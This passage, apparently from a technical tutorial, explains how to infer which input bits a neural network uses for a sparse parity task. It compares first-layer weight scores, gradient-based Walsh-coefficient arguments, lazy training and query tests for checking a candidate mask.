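The plain column norm ranks bit 1 first, so the top-two rule returns a wrong mask. The gap rule does better here because it returns the mask plus one extra bit, which a few queries can eliminate. In general, a good way to use the scores is to narrow down the candidate bits, then use queries to find the mask among them. If the scores narrow 50 bits down to 12, only 4,096 possible masks remain. By the Hoeffding bound from the previous section, about 2,700 queries are enough to estimate all their coefficients to within 0.1 with a failure probability of 1%.

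The gap rule always returns a mask, even for an untrained network, so the size of the gap matters. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance s², the squared norm of a column with m entries, one per hidden unit, has mean ms² and standard deviation s²√(2m). Its relative spread is therefore √(2/m), which is 45% for 10 hidden units and 4.5% for 1,000. Among 50 untrained columns of 1,000 entries each, the largest norm is typically about 5% above the average, so a top column that stands out by only that much in a trained network is not evidence of a mask.

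The weights can sometimes also prove that a bit is irrelevant. Flipping bit i changes the input of unit j by 2|Wⱼᵢ|, and a ReLU never magnifies a change, so the raw output changes by at most 2Σⱼ|vⱼWⱼᵢ|. In the example, this bound is 0.64 for bit 3 and 0.68 for bit 5. The raw output is never closer to zero than 0.96, so flipping either bit cannot change its sign. The bound for bit 1 is 1.2, which is more than 0.96, so it doesn't show whether bit 1 is relevant. There is no equally simple proof that a bit is relevant, since a large weight may have no effect on the decisions.

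All of these scores need one column per input bit. They still work if the network takes raw 0s and 1s instead of signs, because a weight w on a raw bit acts like −w/2 on the sign plus a change in the bias, which halves every column alike. They can't be applied to the first layer of a standard Transformer, because it uses the same embedding weights at every position of the string and so has no separate column for each bit.

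### The gradient as a Walsh coefficient

No single bit of a parity correlates with the label, but training still enlarges the weights on mask bits because the nonlinearity in each hidden unit has its own Walsh expansion.

Take a single neuron with output f(x) = σ(b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ) and label y = χ_S(x). The correlation loss is −y f(x), averaged over all inputs. Let h(x) be the slope of σ at the neuron's current input, which for a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

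−(the average of χ_S(x) xᵢ h(x)).

The product χ_S(x)xᵢ is again a parity, on S without i if i is in S and on S with i added if it is not. The gradient on wᵢ is therefore

- −ĥ(S \ {i}) if i is in the mask,
- −ĥ(S ∪ {i}) if it is not.

For a mask of k bits, the gradient on each mask bit's weight is a coefficient of h of degree k − 1, and the gradient on every other weight is a coefficient of degree k + 1. When k is small compared with n, the high-degree coefficients of a threshold function like h are usually smaller than the low-degree ones. In that case, gradient descent changes the weights on the mask bits faster than the other weights.

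In a two-layer network, the gradient on Wⱼᵢ is the same expression multiplied by vⱼ. The correlation loss is rare in practice, but the common losses behave like it at the start of training, when the raw output f is close to zero. There, the hinge loss max(1 − yf, 0) has slope −y in f, the same as the correlation loss. The slope is about −2y for the squared loss (f − y)² and about −y/2 for the logistic loss, so only the step size changes. Once the outputs grow, the two-case formula stays exact only for the correlation loss and, while yf is below 1, for the hinge loss.

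### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues turn this observation into a condition for recovering the mask. A function h has a Fourier gap of γ at S if, for every bit i in S and every bit j outside it,

|ĥ(S \ {i})| ≥ |ĥ(S ∪ {j})| + γ.

Their proposition is that if h has a gap of γ > 0 and we know every entry of the gradient to within less than γ/2, then the k entries with the largest absolute values are exactly those at the mask bits. To prove this, take a mask bit i and any other bit j. The estimate at i is larger in absolute value than |ĥ(S \ {i})| − γ/2. The estimate at j is smaller in absolute value than |ĥ(S ∪ {j})| + γ/2, which is at most |ĥ(S \ {i})| − γ/2 by the gap condition, so it is smaller than the estimate at i.

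Each entry of the gradient on a batch of training examples is an average of terms between −1 and +1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. For a ReLU neuron with n input bits, a batch of 8 ln(2n/δ)/γ² examples is enough to bring all n entries within the required accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ.

The gap can be calculated exactly when all the weights have the same absolute value, n is odd and the bias is small. If the weights are all positive, the neuron is active when most of the signs are +1, so h is (1 + majority)/2, and the Walsh coefficients of majority have a closed formula. Making some of the weights negative changes only the signs of the coefficients. For even k, Barak and colleagues show that the coefficient on mask bits is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the one on other bits. For n = 51 and δ = 0.01, the numbers are:

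| Mask size | Gradient on mask bits | Gradient on other bits | Sufficient batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 24,000 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 64 million |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 17 billion |

The mask bits stand out by a factor of about 16 for k = 4 and 9 for k = 6. But the difficulty of finding a large mask by gradient descent shows up in the absolute size of the signal, which becomes so small that most of the examples go into averaging out the noise.

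### A neuron with five equal weights

A ReLU neuron with five weights of +1 and no bias is small enough to check by hand. It is active when at most two of its inputs are −1, which happens on 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 of the 32 inputs. Each coefficient of h is the sum of the relevant parity over these 16 inputs, divided by 32:

| Number of −1s | Inputs | Sum of x₁ | Sum of x₁x₂x₃ | Sum of x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
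| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | −2 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| Divided by 32 | | 3/16 | −1/16 | 3/16 |

By symmetry, every mask of the same size has the same coefficient.

For the mask {1, 2}, the gradient on bits 1 and 2 has degree 1 and magnitude 3/16, while the gradient on bits 3, 4 and 5 has degree 3 and magnitude 1/16. The Fourier gap, which is the difference between these magnitudes, is 1/8, and the two gradient entries with the largest magnitudes correspond to the bits in the mask. One step with a step size of 4 changes the weights from (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) to (1.75, 1.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75).

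For the mask {1, 2, 3, 4}, the order is reversed. The gradient on each mask bit has degree 3 and magnitude 1/16, while the gradient on bit 5 has degree 5 and magnitude 3/16. The same step gives weights of (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 1.75). Bit 5, the only bit outside the mask, has the largest weight and moved the most, so the gap rule would return {5}.

The ratio (n − k)/(k − 1) shows when to expect this reversal. It drops below 1 once k exceeds (n + 1)/2. With five input bits, it is 3 for a two-bit mask and 1/3 for a four-bit mask. Barak and colleagues prove their lower bound on the gap only for n ≥ 4k, so it covers neither example, although the method works for the two-bit mask. The reversal is not a concern for sparse masks, but support scores can mislead when the mask may cover most of the input.

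Masks of odd size cause a different problem, because a threshold function without a bias has no even-degree coefficients apart from the constant. For k = 3, this makes the gradient zero on every bit. Biases fix this; for instance, a neuron with seven weights of +1 and a bias of −2 is active on 29 of the 128 inputs, and for a three-bit mask the gradient has magnitude 5/128 on mask bits and 3/128 elsewhere.

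### From one gradient to a trained network

The derivation concerns a single gradient, but an analyst usually sees weights after thousands of updates. The concentration can last because a network can compute a parity from the sum of the mask bits alone. For three bits with sum s,

x₁x₂x₃ = −1 + σ(s + 3) − 2σ(s + 1) + 2σ(s − 1),

where σ is the ReLU. As s runs through −3, −1, 1 and 3, the right-hand side alternates between −1 and +1. All three hidden units have the weight row (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), which is the mask written as a 0/1 vector, and only their biases differ. A k-bit parity needs k such units. Any pattern of signs on the mask bits works equally well, provided that the units share it, which is why support scores use absolute values.

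Barak and colleagues start every weight at +1 or −1, use weight decay strong enough to erase these starting values in the first gradient step, and train only the output weights afterwards. The final first-layer matrix is therefore a scaled copy of the first gradient. With exact gradients, n = 51 and k = 4, the columns for the mask bits would be 15.7 times as long as the others. The full theorem requires a much larger n, an even k and a batch of about n^k examples.

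The theorem also requires a wide network. Its proof builds the parity from k hidden units that have suitable biases and whose initial weights on the mask bits all share one particular sign. A given sign pattern on k bits is rare, so the proof requires at least k2ᵏ ln(k/δ) hidden units, or about 380 for k = 4 and δ = 0.01. But the gradient magnitudes in this set-up are the same for every unit, so any one unit reveals the mask. An analyst can therefore find the right mask in the weights of a network that is too narrow to compute the parity.

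Adding width speeds up learning only up to a point. Barak and colleagues trained networks with between one and three million hidden units on three-bit masks over inputs of 30, 40 and 50 bits, with 1,000 runs per setting. Training times levelled off as width increased, whereas a network ten times as wide would learn about ten times as fast if its units searched independently. The main benefit of extra width was that very slow runs became less common.

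Standard networks start from uniform or Gaussian weights, for which nobody has proved a sufficient gap. Barak and colleagues computed exact gradients for such neurons with n = 15 and found gaps comparable to that of majority in a non-negligible share of random draws. Their gap is the difference between the largest gradient entry on the mask and the largest entry off it. A positive gap guarantees that the top entry is a mask bit, but it does not guarantee anything about the other k − 1 mask bits. This is a reason to combine the scores of many units rather than trust one.

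For a neuron with a sine activation, the gap was smaller than majority's at initialisation and grew during training in all ten plotted runs. So later gradients can be more informative than the first. But drifting weights can also hurt, and the researchers suspect this is why training times for larger n grow faster than their simple power law predicts.

The first-layer weights of an extremely wide network may not reveal the mask. With enough random hidden units, a network can fit the labels by adjusting its output weights while the first layer stays near its starting point. Barak and colleagues show that, for features of bounded size, this requires the number of features times the squared norm of the output weights to be at least on the order of the number of possible masks. This is feasible for three bits out of 50, which give 19,600 masks. The columns of W would then look nearly random even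 if the network computed the parity well, but the Walsh coefficient would still be large.

### Evidence from trained networks

The first proofs that gradient descent encodes the mask in the first-layer weights changed the input distribution to make the problem easier. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) considers masks with an odd number of bits, at least three. Half of the examples are uniformly random. In the other half, the mask bits are all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random. Because the number of mask bits is odd, the label in this second half equals their common value.

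The paper then analyzes a single gradient step in its lemmas. On the uniform half, the gradient on a bit outside the mask is tiny for most neurons, on the order of one over the square root of the number of k-bit masks. On the other half, it is exactly zero for neurons whose initial weights on the mask bits sum to zero. The gradient on mask bits is large. As a result, each neuron ends the step with weights close to a multiple of the 0/1 mask vector with probability at least 1/(14√k). For k = 5 this is about 3% of neurons, so unit lists need not agree even where the theory works.

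This result supports the mechanism but not the claim that weights reveal masks that are otherwise hard to find. Averaged over both halves, each mask bit has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and every other bit has zero correlation. An analyst could identify the mask from these correlations using about 300 labelled 50-bit examples, without training a network.

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) measured the alignment directly in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. In their simulation, 100 hidden bits record which of 100 patterns are present, and the network receives the sum of the present patterns as a vector of 500 numbers. The label is the parity of five of the bits, and the inputs are structured so that each of these five correlates with the label. The true feature is the sum of the five relevant patterns, which plays the role of the mask vector.

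After one gradient step, some of the neurons' weight vectors had begun to cluster around the true feature or its negative. After the second step, the weights were well aligned, with cosine similarities above 0.99. A classifier trained on the hidden units reached about 52% accuracy after the first step and about 100% after the second. Accuracy was low after the first step because the errors on the 95 irrelevant patterns, though individually small, can overwhelm the signal when added together. The second step shrinks these errors relative to the five relevant weights.

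A cosine of 0.99 between a weight vector and the true direction is enough to read a five-bit mask. At most 2% of the vector's squared length lies outside that direction, and however that remainder is spread, the five largest pattern weights are still the right ones. But the network's inputs are mixtures of the hidden bits, so the column norms of W do not correspond to bits. The analyst has to know the patterns and project each weight vector onto them first.

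The result also required structured inputs. When Shi and colleagues made the hidden bits uniformly random, the same kind of network scored close to chance on the test set. Barak and colleagues did succeed on uniform inputs, but their problems were smaller, with up to four mask bits and, in the main experiments, up to 30 input bits.

Shi, Wei and Liang generalised their idea in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023). The paper defines a gradient feature as a direction that a randomly initialised neuron's gradient approximates with at least a given probability and strength. It proves that a sufficiently wide network learns to perform about as well as the best network built from such features. Ignoring signs, the cosine between the gradient and the true feature for the five-weight neuron above is 0.93 with the two-bit mask but 0.55 with the four-bit mask.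 With 51 weights and a four-bit mask, the cosine is 0.98.

More recent work gets concentrated weights without gradients. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) train networks whose units each output the sign of a weighted sum, +1 or −1. Their algorithm repeatedly projects the weights and unit values onto sets of constraints. One constraint fixes the squared length of each unit's weight vector at m, its number of inputs. Another keeps the weighted sum at least √(m/σ) away from zero on every training example, where σ is now a number the user chooses.

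The second constraint, the margin, limits how many inputs a unit can use. An input is relevant if flipping it changes the unit's output for at least one setting of the other inputs. For that setting, the weighted sum of the other inputs must be smaller in absolute value than the relevant input's weight, so the total either before or after the flip is no further from zero than the size of that weight. Every relevant weight must therefore be at least as large as the margin in absolute value. If r inputs are relevant, the squared length m is at least r × m/σ, so r is at most σ. This argument assumes that training included every combination of the unit's relevant inputs.

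This also gives an exact cut-off for such units, because any weight smaller than the margin belongs to an irrelevant input. However, an irrelevant input can also have a weight equal to or larger than the margin. For example, the unit sign(3x₁ + x₂ + x₃) always outputs x₁, so x₂ and x₃ are irrelevant, but their weights equal the unit's margin of 1.

Elser and Lal tested the method on data from random five-layer logic circuits with 32 input bits, in which each gate copies one value or combines two or three. They set σ to 3 and gave every unit one extra constant input, so each first-layer weight vector had a squared length of 33. A unit that copies one bit should have a single nonzero weight of ±√33 (about ±5.7), and a unit that combines three inputs should have three nonzero weights of ±√11 (about ±3.3). The first-layer weights clustered close to these values. Weights in later layers varied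 more, partly because two units sometimes carry the same value and the next unit can divide its weight between them.

Test accuracy appeared to be approaching 100% with 256 or more training strings, while a standard network trained by gradient descent on the same data showed no sign of reaching it. The histograms are good evidence that the weights show which bits each first-layer unit uses when the training method forces sparsity. However, these units compute copies, ANDs, ORs and majorities rather than parities, and a single threshold unit cannot compute the XOR of two bits. Three equal weights could mean a majority gate, whose Walsh expansion has four coefficients of equal size, or one part of a three-bit parity that later layers complete. Telling these two cases apart requires a Walsh coefficient as well as the weights.

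## When weights and coefficients disagree

A column of zeros in the first-layer matrix W proves that the output does not depend on that input bit, provided the bit has no other path into the network, such as a skip connection. A large column does not prove that the output depends on the bit, because later layers can cancel its effect. A large Walsh coefficient on S proves that the output agrees with χ_S, or with its negation, more often than chance on inputs like those sampled. It does not show how the network computes the parity, because many different sets of weights produce the same function.

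If f̂(S) is nonzero, the output depends on every bit in S, so each of those bits must have a nonzero column in the first-layer weight matrix. But an irrelevant bit can also have a large column, and bits with equal influence can have columns of very different sizes.

### Small networks written out in full

The first section built a parity from two ReLU units:

x₁x₂ = σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) − 1.

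Changing the second unit's outgoing weight from 1 to −1 and the constant from −1 to +1 changes the network's sign output from XOR to AND. Since σ(s) − σ(−s) = s, the raw output becomes 1 + x₁ + x₂, which is negative only when both inputs are −1, the sign that stands for the bit 1. The first layer and the sizes of the outgoing weights don't change, so the column norms and the output-weighted norms are the same for both functions. The Walsh coefficients differ, because AND has the expansion 0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂.

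Two older scores also combine the weights on both sides of the hidden layer. Garson's score, from 1991, adds up the weights on all paths from an input to the output and scales the total against those of the other inputs, as R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013) explains. It uses absolute values, so it loses the signs. Olden's connection-weight score, which keeps the signs, is defined in the package documentation on CRAN, an archive of R software, as the sum of Wⱼᵢvⱼ over all hidden units j.

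The table compares the scores on the XOR network, the AND network and a copy of the XOR network with two extra units. Both extra units compute σ(2x₃), and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1.

| Network | Bit | Column norm | Garson | Olden | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 or 2 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 or 2 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| XOR with extra pair | 1 or 2 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
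| XOR with extra pair | 3 | 2.83 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two extra units cancel on every input, so bit 3 has no effect on the output, but its column of first-layer weights has twice the norm of the mask bits' columns. Weighting by the outgoing weights doesn't help, because both units' outgoing weights have absolute value 1.

Olden's score is zero for both relevant bits of the XOR network. This follows from writing the ReLU as σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. If the hidden units have no biases, the |z|/2 terms stay the same when every input changes sign, so they contain only parities of even degree. The z/2 terms add up to the sum over all bits of xᵢ times half of bit i's Olden score. Olden's score for bit i is therefore twice the raw output's coefficient on {i}, which is zero for any parity of two or more bits. This relationship fails when the hidden units have biases. The three-unit network for x₁x₂x₃ in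 the previous section has outgoing weights of 1, −2 and 2, so each mask bit gets a score of 1 even though its coefficient is zero.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, found that the connection-weight score did best on simulated data with a known ranking. Its average similarity to the true ranking was 0.92, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods, and Garson's score did worst. This result doesn't carry over to parity.

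The scaling problem from the previous section can make the column norm even more misleading. If we add a unit σ(10x₃) with an outgoing weight of 0.001 to the XOR network, bit 3 shifts the raw output by at most 0.01, but its column norm is about seven times that of a mask bit.

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during training, tends to reduce both problems. It pushes each unit's incoming and outgoing weights towards similar norms, and it shrinks pairs of units that cancel each other.

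Bits in the parity can have unequal column norms even if every hidden unit helps compute it. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) constructs networks with 8, 6 and 4 hidden units for the same three-bit parity. All three have a sign-output coefficient of 1 on the mask, so measuring that output can't distinguish them. In the six-unit network, two units have weights of ±10 on bit 3, and the other weights are ±1. The column norms are 2.4, 2.4 and 14.3, so the largest-gap rule returns {3}, although all three bits have influence 1. The output-weighted norms are 20.0, 20.0 and 24.5, which give the right mask.

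Merrill and colleagues also trained networks with 40 input bits and 1,000 hidden units on three-bit parities. In five runs, the number of units that ended up controlling the output was 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. They speculate that training finds variants of their six- and eight-unit constructions, but the matching counts are fairly weak evidence for this.

### First layers that barely move

In lazy training, a network learns while its first layer stays close to its random starting point. One way to produce this is to multiply the network's output by a large factor α, as *An analytic theory of shallow networks dynamics for hinge loss classification* (2020) does. The output then changes substantially when each weight moves by only about 1/α.

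The change is easy to miss in the column norms. Suppose a layer has 1,000 hidden units with Gaussian initial weights of standard deviation 1, and training moves each weight on a mask bit by 0.01. The squared norm of that bit's column typically changes by less than 0.1%, while the squared norms of untrained columns already vary by about 4.5%. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) reports the same difficulty for the singular values of lazily trained layers, and finds that subtracting the initial weights makes structure visible. This is a good reason to save the initial weights and use the movement score.

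High training accuracy does not rule out lazy training. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs, keeping the first layer of one fixed. The two fitted the training data equally well, but the one with the fixed layer had a much higher test error.

Good test accuracy doesn't rule it out either. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), the task is to decide whether two symbols are the same, which is closely related to XOR. The lazy network could learn this task from enough different training symbols, even though its hidden weights showed no clear structure. The paper's upper bound on the test error suggests that the number of symbols needed grows at most with the square of the input dimension.

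For sparse parities, though, lazy training needs a lot of data. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that methods with fixed features cannot reach low squared error on a parity of k out of n bits unless the number of examples grows at least as n^k. Daniely and Malach prove that no polynomial-size linear model on fixed features can approximate the family of parity problems they study. There are about 16 million ways to choose six of 50 bits, so a network that learned one of these parities from 100,000 examples probably changed its first layer.

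### Several masks in one network

Suppose a network has two outputs, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, each built from its own two ReLU units. All four columns of W have norm 1.41, so the norms don't show whether the masks are {1, 2} and {3, 4} or {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The rows of W show the correct pairing, because each unit has nonzero weights on only one pair of inputs. The analyst can also compute the output-weighted norm separately for each output. Walsh coefficients avoid the problem because the analyst measures them on one output at a time.

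A single output can also depend on several masks. The sign of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ is the majority of three parities, and six ReLU units with six equally long columns can compute it. By the expansion of the three-bit majority, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} each have a coefficient of 0.5, and the six-bit mask has a coefficient of −0.5. A reader who tests only the six-bit mask, which the equal columns suggest, could conclude that the network has half learned an inverted six-bit parity. Again, the rows show the separate masks, while the column lengths show only that all six bits are used. Shi and colleagues find the same structure in training when labels depend on a sum of parities on separate blocks of bits, where the gradient provides one feature per block.

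### Inputs without their own columns

A Transformer has no first-layer column for each bit, so an analyst might instead look at its attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024), a four-layer Transformer with four heads per layer learned a parity of six out of 20 bits from 10,000 examples, about 1% of all inputs. Its accuracy jumped to 100% when all the attention heads had become sparse, with each concentrating on a few positions. With a million examples, the model failed to learn and its attention stayed spread out.

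Sparse attention is a reasonable source of candidate bits, but a network can compute a parity without it. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for a Transformer to compute a sparse parity. In one, attention selects the mask bits. In the other, the feed-forward layer selects them and attention is uniform over all positions, so the attention weights give every bit the same score. In a deep Transformer, a bit whose position gets little attention in one layer may still matter, because it may reach the output through another position.

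### Column norms and influence

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that, in a trained network with weights W, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP) or to some power of it. Later papers call this the Neural Feature Ansatz. The AGOP describes how the inputs affect the raw output f, with the inputs treated as real numbers. It is the n × n matrix whose entry for bits i and l is the average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂xₗ) over the training inputs.

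The useful entries of both matrices here are on the diagonal. In WᵀW they are the squared column norms, and in the AGOP they are the mean squared derivatives for each bit. A mean squared derivative resembles an influence, but it measures the effect of a tiny change in the bit instead of a flip. In the XOR network, the derivative with respect to x₁ is ±1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. When the signs differ, both ReLUs have input 0, where software usually sets the slope to 0. The mean squared derivative is therefore 0.5, although the influence is 1.

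The power affects how much the column norms differ between bits. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses 1/2 for networks with one hidden layer. If both matrices are diagonal, a bit whose mean squared derivative is 100 times another's then has a column norm only about three times as large. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the right power is 1/L for a network of L layers with no nonlinearities. They assume training in infinitesimally small steps, with either layers that start balanced in size or weight decay that balances them over time.

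In experiments on many ordinary networks, WᵀW correlates strongly with the AGOP. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.97 on four tasks with photographs of faces. On 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation for each layer was above 0.85. However, for the tabular datasets they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW, so these results are better evidence for the movement score than for the plain column norm.

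They also tested a prediction by intervening on the inputs. In a network trained to detect lipstick, both matrices unexpectedly pointed to the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.66%, but replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

The link can fail for nonlinear networks, as the XOR network with the cancelling pair shows. Its AGOP has zeros for bit 3, while WᵀW has its largest entry there, and the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.45 whatever the power. Tansley and colleagues give σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) as a counterexample with no redundant units. Its WᵀW is the identity matrix, but its AGOP has nonzero off-diagonal entries. Adding a third unit with weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 0 makes the link hold exactly, even though the unit has no effect on the output. The counterexample is harmless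 for support scores, since the two inputs score equally under both matrices.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more worrying example. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and each input is 0, 1 or 2. Almost all the training data is the single point (1, 1, 0, 0), where the output is sensitive only to the first two inputs, so these dominate the AGOP. But the network needs much larger weights to compute x₃x₄ than 0.02x₁x₂. After training, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.068. The example depends on extremely lopsided data. Uniformly random strings avoid this problem, but natural inputs could produce a milder version of it.

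The same paper derives an exact formula for networks trained with weight decay. If λ is the strength of the weight decay and ℓ the loss on one example, then once the gradient with respect to W is zero,

squared norm of column i = −(1/λ) × the average of xᵢ ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ over the training examples.

The formula follows from multiplying the gradient condition λW + ∇L = 0, where L is the average loss, on the left by Wᵀ. If the raw output does not respond to small changes in bit i at any training input, the right-hand side is zero for that bit, and so is its column of W. A cancelling pair therefore cannot survive if training with weight decay fully converges. But a column can still be large for a bit that changes the raw output without ever changing its sign. The formula is also of little use earlier in training. In the paper's image networks, the correlation between its two sides was low for most of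 the run and rose to near-perfect at the end.

Mean squared derivatives don't require a first-layer matrix, so they can also provide support scores for other models. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) uses them to reweight the inputs of a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between examples, and then refits the model. Boix-Adsera and colleagues applied a related procedure with the AGOP to parities of two, three and four out of 50 bits, using 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples. After five rounds, the matrices were concentrated on the mask bits.

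The theory is unsettled, and *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) still describes the link as a proposed connection. This link justifies trying the bits with large columns first when looking for masks, but the test is still necessary.

### Propose a mask, then test it

The analyst can use the weights to choose a candidate mask and a Walsh coefficient to test it:

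1. Compute the output-weighted norms, or the movement scores if the initial weights are available, and write down one candidate S.
2. Draw fresh random inputs and estimate f̂(S) only.
3. Redraw all the bits outside S at once, keep the bits in S fixed, and count how often the sign output changes. Then flip the bits in S one at a time.

The analyst chose S before drawing the inputs, so the estimate needs no correction for the number of possible masks. The 1,060 queries for one mask are enough, and the analyst computes one average instead of the 18 million needed for all masks of up to six out of 50 bits. Trying ten candidate masks raises the number of queries only to about 1,520.

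Using the weights saves the most queries when the coefficient is small and the flipping vote can fail. If the weights suggest the right candidate, about 4,240 queries are enough to measure a coefficient of 0.1 to within 0.05, while the Goldreich-Levin search needs roughly 510 million.

Redrawing all the bits outside S at random tests them together. Let x and x′ agree on S and be independent elsewhere. By orthogonality, the average of f(x)f(x′) is the total energy of the masks contained in S. The sign outputs therefore differ with probability equal to half the energy of the masks that include an outside bit. If 461 pairs produce no change, then with 99% confidence this energy is below 0.02, and so is the influence of every outside bit. This takes 922 queries for any n. Flipping 47 outside bits one by one would need about 20,300 queries to guarantee the same bound on every bit's influence,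 so single flips are better used to find which bits are responsible when the joint test detects a change.

The tests also help to explain why a candidate failed:

| Network's rule | Candidate S | Coefficient on S | Changes when outside bits are redrawn | Changes when a bit in S flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃x₇x₁₂ | {3, 7, 12} | 1 | 0% | 100% for each bit |
| x₃x₇x₁₂ | {3, 7} | 0 | 50% | 100% for each bit |
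| x₃x₇x₁₂ | {3, 7, 12, 20} | 0 | 0% | 0% for bit 20, 100% for the others |
| AND of bits 1 and 2 | {1, 2} | −0.5 | 0% | 50% for each bit |
| Majority of x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and x₅x₆ | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | −0.5 | 0% | 50% for each bit |

If the network matches χ_S on all 1,060 fresh inputs, step 3 adds little. With 99% confidence, the network then disagrees with the parity on fewer than 0.44% of inputs, so all other masks together hold less than 2% of the energy.

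Step 3 matters more when the coefficient has an intermediate size, as in the last two rows. If redrawing the outside bits changes nothing, the analyst can set them at random, query every combination of the bits in S and apply the exact Walsh transform. This takes four queries for the AND and 64 for the majority, and the transform shows the three two-bit masks directly. If the weights yield no candidate, as can happen with lazy training or uniform attention, the analyst must return to the flipping vote or the Goldreich-Levin search.

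## Reading a network that has learned only part of the rule

A network may learn only part of a parity rule because training stopped too early, there were too few examples, or the training inputs all came from a restricted part of the input space. Comparing the network's accuracy on different inputs usually shows which of these happened.

| Cause | Training examples | New inputs of the same kind | Uniformly random inputs |
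|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early, with fresh examples at every step | often near 50% | the same | the same |
| Too few examples | 100% | near 50% | near 50% |
| Restricted training inputs | 100% | 100% | often much lower |

### Progress while accuracy stays at 50%

Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, using a fresh batch of random examples at every step. They used two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single neurons with zigzag or sine activations, a small Transformer, and "PolyNets", which output the product of k weighted sums. They varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024 and tried three kinds of random initialization and three losses. They counted a combination of these settings as successful if, for at least one of four learning rates, at least five of 25 runs classified 8,192 random inputs without error within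 100,000 steps.

Every combination passed, except that the Transformer and the networks with only k hidden units needed batches of at least 16. Because the test is lenient, passing it shows only that gradient descent can find these masks, and any single run may still be unlikely to find them.

In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly. None of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, though some would have if training were a random search over masks. Runs that shared their initial weights took similar amounts of time even when their training examples differed, so the length of the plateau depends mostly on the initialization.

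The weights change steadily during the plateau. Each step adds the true gradient plus noise from the batch. The noise accumulates like a random walk, so its contribution after t steps is proportional to √t. The true gradient on a mask bit keeps roughly the same direction, so its contribution grows in proportion to t and eventually dominates. The largest change in any weight, which Barak and colleagues use as a progress measure, therefore grows faster than in a network trained on pure noise, even while accuracy is flat. In their plots of individual weights, the loss starts to improve only once the weights on the mask bits exceed all the others.

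One of their idealised networks is simple enough to calculate exactly. It divides the input into k blocks with one mask bit in each, and outputs the product of k weighted sums, one per block. With exact gradients of the correlation loss, only the weights on the mask bits change. If k = 3 and every weight starts at 1, each mask weight w grows at the rate w², so w = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. For three blocks of 100 bits, this gives:

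| Time t | Weights on mask bits | All other weights | Sign output's coefficient on the mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 0.004 | 50.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 51.5% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 66.1% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 0.87 | 93.7% |

Three quarters of the way through training, the network's accuracy is barely above chance, but its weights on the mask bits are already four times as large as those on the other bits. Barak and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3, the share of training time spent below 51% accuracy approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

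However, two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units and the activation zᵏ had no plateau. Their error fell steadily from the start, and it fell faster with more units and larger batches. ReLU networks of the same widths still had plateaus.

### When the function gives the mask away

If the labels are free of errors and the inputs are uniformly random, the test accuracy a is the fraction of inputs on which the network agrees with the true parity. The true mask's coefficient is therefore 2a − 1, so the analyst knows what size to look for before knowing the mask. Since the squared coefficients sum to 1, at most 1/(2a − 1)² masks can have coefficients that large. An estimate from m queries has a standard error of about 1/√m, so the coefficient is about four standard errors from zero when m = 16/(2a − 1)².

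| Accuracy | Coefficient | Most masks that can be this large | Queries for four standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 4 | 64 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 | 400 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 | 1,600 |
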